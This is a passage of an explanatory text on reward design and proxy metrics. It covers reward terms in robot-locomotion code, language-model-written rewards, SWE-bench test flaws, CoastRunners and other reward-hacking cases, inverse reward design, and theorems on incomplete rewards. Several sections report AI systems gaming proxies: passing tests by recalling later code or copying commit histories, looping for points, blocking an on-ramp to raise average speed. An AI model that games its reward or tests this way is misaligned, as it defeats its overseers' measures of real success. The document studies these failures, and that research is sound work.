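Changing the time step also alters the balance between reward terms. *Hunamoid Gym学习*, a set of notes on another related codebase, explains that the software multiplies every weight by the time step to keep totals consistent. This works for terms calculated at every step. If a designer halves the step from 0.02 s to 0.01 s, the robot earns half as much per step for following its commands but takes twice as many steps, so the total is unchanged. The air-time reward, however, is given only when a foot lands. Each foot lands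 as often as before but earns half as much per landing, so the air-time reward loses half its influence. A penalty on the squared change in joint targets between steps, as in *HORIZON*, would fall to about a quarter for the same movement, because each change is half as large.

Simulators also represent the same quantity differently. LeggedGym-Ex warns that Isaac Gym and Genesis use different orders for the four numbers that describe a robot's orientation. The usual starting value, (0, 0, 0, 1), means "not rotated" in Isaac Gym but a 180-degree turn about the vertical axis in Genesis. Reward terms that depend on the direction the robot is facing would then be wrong even if every weight were correct.

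These problems are easier to find in code than in a paper. The 2021 paper gives joint accelerations a weight of −0.001, while the Go1 code uses −0.00000025, which is 4,000 times smaller. At the paper's weight, one joint accelerating at 100 rad/s² would subtract 10 points per second from the reward, far more than the robot could earn by walking perfectly. The printed value is probably a mistake. The paper's weight for collisions is also a thousand times smaller than the one in Context7's example. Weights copied from working code have at least been run, whereas a designer who copied the paper's could spend days trying to work out why the robot stood still.

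### Rewards written by a language model

Language models that automate trial and error often start by reading the simulator's code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a version of that loop that many later systems have built on:

1. A script extracts the code that defines what the robot can sense and do, and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code and a short description of the task.
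2. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards in Python. Each one reports the value of its terms separately.
3. The software trains a policy on each reward and gives the policy a score, called F.
4. The software keeps the reward with the best score and summarises how F and each term changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the best reward and the summary, then writes 16 new rewards. It can change a constant, reshape a term or add a new one.

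The summary is included because F shows how well a policy did but not why. The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, or up to 400 training runs per task. Eureka's rewards beat the benchmark designers' rewards on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, so they probably favoured the humans. But Eureka selected its rewards by F, and the human designers may also have cared about things that F doesn't measure.

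Ma and his co-authors took F from the benchmarks. For tasks with two robot hands, F measures only whether the robot succeeded. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it is forward speed. GPT-4 writes the reward that helps the robot learn, but the benchmark's author has already defined success. This resembles Booth and colleagues' advice to write one reward that defines the problem and another that helps the algorithm learn. That approach works as intended only if the first reward defines the problem well, and a benchmark author may have chosen F as a quick way to compare algorithms.

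If the legged_gym reward went through this loop with speed as F, the loop would keep the air-time term only if it made the robot faster. The same would apply to any term included for appearance or to protect the motors.

### Better searches for the same score

Later work has mostly improved the search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree of all the rewards tried so far, with their scores and training summaries. To choose which reward to develop next, it weighs each reward's score against how often the search has explored that branch, and also uses the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce expert behaviour. The model then makes one of five kinds of change, such as adjusting the weights, borrowing terms from another high-scoring reward, or writing a deliberately different reward.

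The researchers compared RF-Agent with Eureka and with REvolve, a 2025 method that evolves new rewards from a population of earlier ones. Each method could try 80 rewards per task, all written by GPT-4o. In the table, 0 is the result of training directly on F, and 1 is the result of training on the benchmark's human-written reward.

| Method | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
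|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |

More than half of RF-Agent's average comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. On that task, the human reward scored 0.11 and direct training scored 0.04. Scores are measured against the gap between those two, which is so small that RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as nearly 11 times the human result. RF-Agent is still ahead when this task is left out, but by much less.

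On ten harder two-handed tasks, each method could try 512 rewards. On tasks where human-written rewards already worked well, RF-Agent matched or slightly beat them, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the human-written rewards' success rate on several of these tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods need a lot of computation, since every candidate reward requires training a policy.

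We also can't easily tell how original these rewards are. Ma and colleagues argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned much about the benchmarks, because they came out around or after its training cutoff. That argument doesn't apply to later models, whose training data may include the published human rewards, so hiding the reward file doesn't guarantee that a model writes from scratch. A designer who avoids copying a template might still get parts of it from the model without knowing where they came from.

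### Who ranks the candidates

Most of these systems still depend on a benchmark author's idea of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* classifies 12 methods by how they rank candidate rewards. For methods that originally relied on people, it uses automated versions. Eight of the 12 use the benchmark's score, one uses a vision-language model's ratings of images of the robot, and one uses a language model's preferences. The other two don't rank the candidates.

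Replacing the benchmark's score with a model's ratings doesn't have to reduce performance much. The researchers' own loop has two versions, which differ only in how they rank candidates. The one using the benchmark's hand-written reward came first overall, and the one using a vision-language model came second. However, the researchers measured performance by benchmark score, so the ranking doesn't show which version produced the behaviour people would prefer.

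A model that judges images can also score a task without seeing its outcome. In the same study, the camera angle hid the outcome in some of the clips the judge rated, and people discovered this only by looking at the clips. The researchers also found mistakes in some task descriptions. A designer who uses such a system no longer has to choose every reward term, but still has to check the task description, what the judge can see, and whether a higher score would be worth having.

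### Tests as a reward for coding models

Most serious software projects have automated tests in their repositories. These are short programs that run part of the software and check the result. Developers of coding models can use them as another ready-made metric to grade a model's work.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a benchmark turns a repository's history into tasks. Each task is built from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the change that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests, and writes its own change, called a patch.

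The software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch breaks anything else. The model succeeds only if every test passes.

A developer can use the same task for training by letting the model make many attempts and giving each one 1 point if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Unlike a robot reward full of inherited constants, this reward has no weights to balance or units to convert. Anyone who reruns it should get the same result, and it takes little enough compute to use thousands of times.

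The quality of a metric based on a repository's tests depends on those tests. The people who wrote them were usually checking one particular fix, so they didn't need tests that would accept every correct solution or reject every bad one.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks selected from 1,699 candidates. Three experts reviewed each candidate to remove bad tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

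In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one example, the issue was a request to add type information to a program's diagrams of code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue. A model could solve the problem and still fail because it had given the function a different name.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One mathematical task described a single missing solution to an equation, but the original change had fixed three issues and the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

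The audit covered 138 tasks that a strong model found difficult, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the audit found flaws in 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of all 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, had estimated between 5% and 10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI develops coding models and has an interest in how people measure them, but it had created one of the benchmarks it criticized and recommended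 the other.

Training a model on such tasks might do little harm when no attempt can pass, because every attempt would earn zero and the reward wouldn't favour any of them. A task that a few attempts can pass for the wrong reason is worse. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a particular parameter. The tests required that parameter, but the issue didn't clearly ask for it. A reward based on those tests would favour remembering later versions of the software over understanding the issue.

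The Decoder also reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A reward based on the benchmark's tests would have given those models full marks for the copied solutions.

### Tests that accept code people would reject

OpenAI's first audit looked at tasks that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides better evidence about lenient tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and decide whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell them who had written the patches.

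Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test pass rates. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

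Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code in ways the tests missed, and some didn't solve the original problem. The maintainers had agreed to overlook one common fault, the lack of new tests, so ordinary reviewers might have been stricter. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study dated from 2025, and later ones may do better.

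The most important question for reward design is whether approval keeps rising as models get better at passing tests. METR found that the adjusted test score rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than approval. However, the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The models also differed in many other ways, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of training on tests.

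METR's results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected an acceptable patch for only one of them. This may be because a flawed test causes a wrong result only when a patch is otherwise good enough, and many of these patches weren't. The sample is also small and covers just three projects.

Tests are an even weaker guide to security. One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a widely used web framework whose username check accepted names ending in an invisible line break. The existing tests passed despite this mistake, and developers added a test for it only when they fixed it. A reward for passing tests doesn't penalize a coding model for flaws the tests don't cover, including ones an attacker could exploit.

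The tests also don't measure whether a model stayed within the request. If someone asks for a one-line correction and the model rewrites half the file, every test may still pass, but a maintainer would have to review hundreds of lines instead of one.

### From benchmark flaws to training rewards

OpenAI and METR studied benchmarks, which measure models after training, so we can only infer that tests cause the same problems when used as rewards. Developers may train on better tasks than those in public benchmarks, but training usually needs many more tasks, and checking each one is expensive. SWE-bench Verified still had at least 82 flawed tasks after three experts had reviewed every candidate, so a larger, automatically collected set would probably have more.

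Goodhart's law is also a bigger problem in training than in evaluation. A model may tend to write readable code even if the tests don't require it, but if training rewards only passing tests, that tendency will last only as long as it doesn't lower the pass rate.

A developer could add terms to the reward for readability, security and patch size, but would then have to measure each one and choose its weight. Maintainers can't review every attempt during training, but they can review a sample of the patches that pass the tests. A falling approval rate would show that the model is getting better at passing the tests without writing code they would accept.

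## Metrics taken from toy environments

A toy environment is a simplified world that researchers use to study learning, such as a board game, a grid of squares or a loop of road. Its maker usually supplies a score, which anyone training a program there can use as the reward. Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food in one corner and water in another, is a typical example. Its runs take little computing time, and everyone agrees on what counts as success.

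A toy environment's score is sufficient because the designer has left out most of what could go wrong. In Hungry Thirsty, nothing can break and nobody else needs the food, so the number of time steps on which the agent is fed covers every outcome that matters. A robot fetching food in a real kitchen could score just as well while knocking over glasses or taking food from someone else's plate.

### Games whose rules settle the metric

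Gilbert and colleagues include a reward report for MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without prior knowledge of how they work. The report's entry on metrics, only a few lines long, gives win rate as the metric for two-player games and describes it as the only direct one.

The rules also settle questions that would otherwise require judgement. Suppose one Go program wins 90% of its games by half a point and loses the rest by 30 points, while another wins 80% by 20 points and loses the rest by 10. The first program's average margin is −2.55 points and the second's is +14, but the first is the better player because a narrow win in Go counts as much as a large one.

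A win rate also depends on the opponents, so the report converts it into an Elo rating, which accounts for their strength. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 76% of the time.

The report notes that for games, "the simulator is reality". A program that trains by playing Go faces the same rules in a match, whereas a traffic controller trained in a simulator must then work on roads with real drivers. The right metric doesn't guarantee good play, though. AlphaGo's reward was not at fault when it lost the fourth of its five games against Lee Sedol in 2016. It lost because its search failed to identify the importance of his 78th move.

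Even in Go, people cared about outcomes besides winning. The report lists two oversight metrics: whether human opponents improve, and whether they start to play differently. Fan Hui, a professional who lost to AlphaGo in 2015, credited his games against it with his rise from about 600th to 300th in the world rankings. Neither outcome belongs in the reward, because a program rewarded for its opponents' rankings could earn points by losing to them.

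### CoastRunners

Many video games keep a score that is separate from winning. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on one such game, a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the program earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track (DeepMind, 2020), so the best policy was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

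Suppose, for example, that the course has 30 blocks worth 100 points each and takes two minutes to complete. A boat that hits every block and finishes gets 3,000 points. If three of the blocks keep reappearing and a boat can circle through them every five seconds, it gets 300 points a lap, or 7,200 points in two minutes, without ever finishing the race. A bonus for finishing would have to exceed 4,200 points for the finishing boat to score higher, and would have to be larger still if the other boat could circle for longer.

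DeepMind classifies the points for blocks as reward shaping that changes the optimal policy because it isn't potential-based. The reward for the simulated bicycle, which gained points by going forward and back, had the same fault.

The scoring may have worked well for human players, who already wanted to win the race and had the points as an extra goal. The program was trained only on the points. A designer who borrows a game's score therefore has to work out what the highest possible score would require, which may be something no human player would bother to do.

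### From a ring road to a highway

The freeway controller in the Route 24 example also originated in a toy environment. Kreidieh and colleagues first trained it in simulation on a single-lane ring road 1,400 m long with 50 vehicles. Kreidieh (2022) explains in *Efficient Learning Methods for Mixed Autonomy Traffic* that general-purpose traffic simulators are too slow for the millions of steps that training can need, while a ring takes relatively little computation.

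The researchers made the ring resemble the highway in three ways. They gave it roughly the same density of vehicles. They disturbed vehicles at one fixed point as often as cars would merge from the highway's on-ramp. And they let the controller see and direct automated cars only on a stretch as long as the highway section, which Gilbert and colleagues give as 700 m. On the rest of the ring, the automated cars behaved like human drivers.

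After a fixed number of training rounds, the researchers replaced the ring with a straight highway and continued training with the same reward. The ring-trained policy initially did better than all-human traffic on the highway, and further training improved it. Kreidieh concludes that a policy can transfer if the two roads have similar densities and disturbances. These results come entirely from simulation.

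They show that the policy transferred, not that the reward was still sufficient. On a ring, average speed determines throughput because no vehicle can enter or leave. Fifty vehicles on 1.4 km is about 36 per kilometre. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), about 640 vehicles an hour pass any point, and at 10 m/s about 1,290 do. Doubling the speed always doubles the flow, so a reward for speed needs no separate term for throughput.

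On a highway, density can change as well. In the earlier highway results, average speed almost doubled but throughput rose by only 13%. If both figures cover the same stretch of road, the number of vehicles on it fell by roughly 40%. That was a good result there, because fewer cars were stuck in traffic and more got through. But a controller can also reduce density by keeping cars off the road, as the policy in Wu's lecture did when it blocked an on-ramp. No cars wait to join a ring road, so training there could never reveal this flaw in a speed reward.

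The Route 24 deployment is hypothetical, so it provides no further evidence about transfer. In Gilbert and colleagues' story, the highway simulation covers only 500 m, which is too short for stop-and-go waves to develop. The engineers notice the problem because the controller earns less reward on the real road than in simulation, and they extend the stretch to 800 m. Comparing the two rewards helps detect an unrealistic simulator, but it can't detect an outcome that the reward leaves out. In the same story, the city learns about diesel vehicles on residential streets from residents' complaints.

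### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a written reward as evidence about the true objective. This lets a program account for the possibility that the reward may be reliable only in the environment it was written for. In their main example, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt to grass and has never thought about lava, which the robot later encounters.

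Let φ(ξ) count the squares of each terrain on a route ξ, and let w be a list of weights, one for each terrain. The reward for the route is then w · φ(ξ), the sum of each count times its weight. The designer writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃, and φ̃ stands for the average counts on the routes that w̃ produces there. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to good routes according to the true weights w*:

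P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The number β represents the designer's skill. At zero, the designer writes rewards at random, and at high values the designer nearly always writes one that works well in the training world. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(w) is the total of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) corrects for weights that would make every route look good.

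Suppose the training world has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. The designer writes the weights in the first row of the table, and the robot takes the dirt route. All three candidates for the true weights start out equally likely, β is 1, and half of all possible written rewards lead to the dirt route and half to the grass route.

| Candidate for the true weights | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Probability given the written reward |
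|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | −1 | −2 | −1 | 50% |
| Lava is dangerous | −1 | −2 | −8 | 50% |
| Grass is better than dirt | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.02% |

If grass were better than dirt, the dirt route would be worth −12 and the grass route −4, so a competent designer would hardly ever have written this reward. Under the other two candidates, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. Those candidates remain equally likely because neither route crosses lava, even though the designer gave lava a weight of −1.

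Now the robot enters a world where it can take a shortcut over two squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over seven squares of dirt. The written reward gives the shortcut −3 and the detour −7, so a robot that follows it takes the shortcut. If lava is dangerous, however, the shortcut is worth −10. Averaging the two likely candidate rewards gives −6.5 for the shortcut, still slightly better than the detour, so uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot compare the worst cases, −10 for the shortcut and −7 for the detour, and it takes the detour.

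In the experiments, the training worlds were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of each test world. Robots using the method crossed lava less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The task became much harder for all the robots when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot evaluated the route.

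The method also helped when a metric stopped tracking the outcome it stood for. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test world, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot headed for the real target, where the sensors agreed.

A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold in terrain it has never seen. Worst-case planning is sensitive to the choice of zero point, so the researchers had to measure each route against a reference. The average behaviour in the training world worked best. The method requires a lot of planning, and it can't find the true weights if they aren't among the candidates. The experiments used simulated designers, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly, which the formula doesn't allow for.

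The calculation also requires M̃, the world for which the designer wrote the reward. Someone who copies a reward from a toy environment without recording what that environment contained can no longer tell which weights the designer had reason to get right.

### A score that the program never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses toy environments to measure the gap between a reward and what its designer wants. In some of its grids, the program learns from a visible reward while the researchers judge it by a separate performance function.

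In an invented grid example, a robot gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes four steps but breaks a vase, and a route around the vase takes six. The hidden performance function is the same as the reward, except that it also subtracts 20 points if the robot breaks the vase.

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 46 | 26 |
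| Around the vase | 44 | 44 |

Training on the visible reward favours the direct route, and the 20-point gap between its two scores shows how much the reward has missed.

The researchers tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN). With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance functions. The researchers expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to handle a flawed reward. The grids are therefore more useful for testing methods meant to help, such as inverse reward design, than for showing that ordinary training fails.

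A hidden performance function is useful only as long as researchers don't use it to design the algorithm. If they adjust the algorithm until it scores well, the function becomes a tuning metric, and they need new grids to test whether the algorithm copes with other flaws.

Outside toy environments, a second score usually takes a lot of work to obtain. To check automated tests against a separate judgement, METR had to ask project maintainers to review patches by hand, whereas in a grid environment software can compute the hidden score for millions of runs.

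### Choosing environments that expose a bad reward

Designers who can't write a hidden score can still test a reward by watching the behaviour it produces in several environments. Some environments reveal much more than others. In the dirt and grass example, if a robot prefers crossing six squares of dirt to four of grass, its reward penalises each square of grass more than 1.5 times as heavily as a square of dirt. If it also prefers two squares of grass to five of dirt, the ratio must be less than 2.5. A choice between six squares of dirt and twenty of grass would reveal almost nothing, because the robot would choose the dirt under nearly any sensible reward.

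Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) proposes that the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The method treats each reward as evidence about the intended one, as in inverse reward design, and multiplies the probabilities together to find weights that fit them all.

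Researchers compared writing separate rewards with writing a single one, testing 30 people on grid worlds and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

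Ratner and colleagues then varied the environments and worked out how many different rewards would produce the right route in each. Designers finished sooner in environments where many rewards worked than in those where few did, but their rewards gave worse results in new worlds, because a reward could pass the test and still be wrong.

Writing separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-off was trivial, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The method consistently reduced regret with three, five, seven or nine environments, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five. The participants were online workers, and the researchers showed them the route they had to produce, so engineers who are still deciding what they want might benefit less.

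*Assisted Robust Reward Design* automates the choice of the next test. For each possible environment, the software estimates how much the designer's response would reduce its uncertainty about the true weights, then proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction. In the lava example, two candidates with a 50% probability each give one bit of uncertainty. A map without lava would not reduce it, but a map where the candidates lead to different routes could eliminate it, because the designer would have to decide whether crossing lava was acceptable.

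This helps explain why, in tests with simulated designers, the method beat choosing the most difficult scenes. The researchers had defined difficulty by how close other vehicles and traffic cones were to the car. Crowded scenes tended to resemble one another, and the car often already drove well in them under the current reward. A nearly empty road could be more informative if the plausible rewards led to different ways of driving on it.

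The researchers also tried the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed driving rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of rule violation in new scenes, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the proposed scenes led to the fewest violations on average. In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car committed no violations but only narrowly missed another vehicle, so a search for violations would not have found those scenes.

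The study used a simplified car, and other vehicles drove at constant speed. The method has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate scene, which would take far too long if each plan required a full reinforcement-learning run. It can propose only environments it has been given, so if none of the maps contains lava, the designer won't be asked about it.

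## Metrics that are wrongly left out

The designer in the lava example had never thought of lava. Designers also leave out outcomes they know about, because they can't measure them or because the people affected aren't on the team. The case for including such an outcome has three premises.

1. If nothing in the reward depends on an outcome, the outcome has a weight of zero.
2. Training is then indifferent to it. If two policies earn the same return, neither counts as better, however differently they treat the missing outcome.
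3. If the missing outcome competes with a rewarded one for time, money, road space or some other resource, a policy can raise its return by taking that resource away from it.

Thorough training will therefore sacrifice the missing outcome, even for a tiny gain.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this indifference with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and so will probably knock over a vase in its path. The researchers expect such side effects to be harmful on average, because the room may already be the way people want it, and disruptions move it away from that.

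The first premise is about the whole reward, not just its list of terms. The Project Flow formula has no term for collisions, but a policy that causes one loses thousands of points because the run ends. An outcome can also have a term and still count for too little. Knox and colleagues found driving rewards that penalise collisions but would still score a crash higher than staying parked.

The third premise matters most. Without competition, an outcome left out of the reward may get worse, stay the same or improve, as throughput did in the simulations by Kreidieh and colleagues.

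### A theorem about incomplete rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this argument mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that people care about, such as income or clean air. People's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. A robot maximises a proxy that includes fewer than L of these attributes and rises with each one it includes.

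The robot can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0, and C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The attributes compete because, once C(s) = 0, raising one requires lowering another. Each attribute i also has a minimum, b_i. The robot keeps improving the proxy until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

The first theorem is that if the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not yet have converged.

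Ending at the minimum need not be a disaster, so the second theorem identifies when it is. It concerns the set of states that are feasible and have a utility of at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states of the world with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Then a robot optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns can make the set compact, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute adds less to utility.

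For example, two outcomes, a and b, might share ten units of a resource, so a + b = 10. Utility is U = ln a + ln b, but the reward counts only a.

| a (rewarded) | b (left out) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The reward rises in every row. Utility also rises at first, so a designer who checked at (5, 5) would conclude that leaving out b had done no harm. By (6, 4) the gain has gone, and utility then falls without limit as b approaches zero. (The theorem requires a utility that is defined for negative values too, so this example illustrates it without strictly being a case of it.)

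The result changes if an assumption fails. If a can reach 10 and b can reach 6 regardless of each other, the two no longer compete, and C is no longer strictly increasing in both. Maximising a can then leave b at 6, which gives a utility of ln 60 ≈ 4.09, although nothing in the reward keeps b there. If they do compete but a law keeps b at 3 or above, training stops at (7, 3) with a utility of 3.04, only a little below the starting point. A limit outside the reward can therefore prevent most of the damage, as can weak optimisation if it gets no further than (5, 5).

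Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises the sum of any two attributes ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1, which is lower than the site's starting utility.

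Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. The other is to keep changing the reward. At each check, the designer rewards the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", which is roughly the utility gained by putting a little more of the shared resource into them. In the example with logarithms, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At (4, 6) they are 0.25 and 0.17, so the designer should reward only a for now. At (5, 5) they are equal, and the designer should stop.

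The second remedy works only if the designer can see b as well as a, the robot changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react, and the robot never lowers b without gaining something for a. If the robot may waste resources freely, the designer's safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

### Nine faulty rewards

The theorem concerns optimisation carried to its limit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens before that limit, as the learner becomes more capable. They used four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars on a highway, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and at least one faulty proxy, then trained policies on the proxy and scored those policies by the true reward.

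They sorted the faults into three kinds. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right outcomes but gives them the wrong weights. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as speed instead of commuting time. In a scope error, it measures too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on highways may push traffic onto local streets.

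| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
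| COVID | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk counted, treatment cost left out | Ontological | Yes | No |

Two of the nine proxies leave out an outcome, and the true reward fell with both. The proxy with the scope error leaves out a place, and the true reward fell with it too. The researchers built these proxies to study reward hacking, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

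They varied capability mainly by increasing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward and often less true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One of these switches led to the on-ramp blocking that Wu described. With smaller networks, the automated car merged, but with larger ones it stopped instead of merging. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 slow to 22 m/s. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 25 m/s and the average over all 20 is 19 × 25 / 20 = 23.75 m/s. The proxy is therefore higher when one car is stranded, even though its passengers never arrive. A designer who had tested only a small network would have seen cars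 merging normally.

In the COVID task, a policy decides each day whether to raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Policies with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low but imposed rules before the public could see much illness. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because such rules may cause unrest. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it an improvement. The simulation can show that leaving political cost out of the objective changes behaviour, but people have to decide whether it belongs there.

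The insulin task raises the same issue. Its true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would want the safer treatment if an insurer were paying.

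Giving the traffic policy finer control also increased its capability, and this lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More widespread testing, which gave the COVID policy better information, had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. But in the version with a penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points. The rewarded and unrewarded outcomes did not compete there, and no harm followed.

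### Retests and revisions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) revisits three of these tasks with a stricter definition of reward hacking. The definition uses a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as a standard model of human driving. A proxy is a quantity that correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

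In Pan's version of the insulin task, a policy that ignored cost spent too much. Another version swaps the roles of cost and health. Its true reward is the patient's health, and its proxy puts saving money on insulin first. Training on this proxy did great harm to simulated patients. As the argument from competition predicts, either outcome can suffer when the reward neglects it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the missing outcome. It penalises a policy for spending time in situations that are rare under the base policy. The policy maximises

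J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

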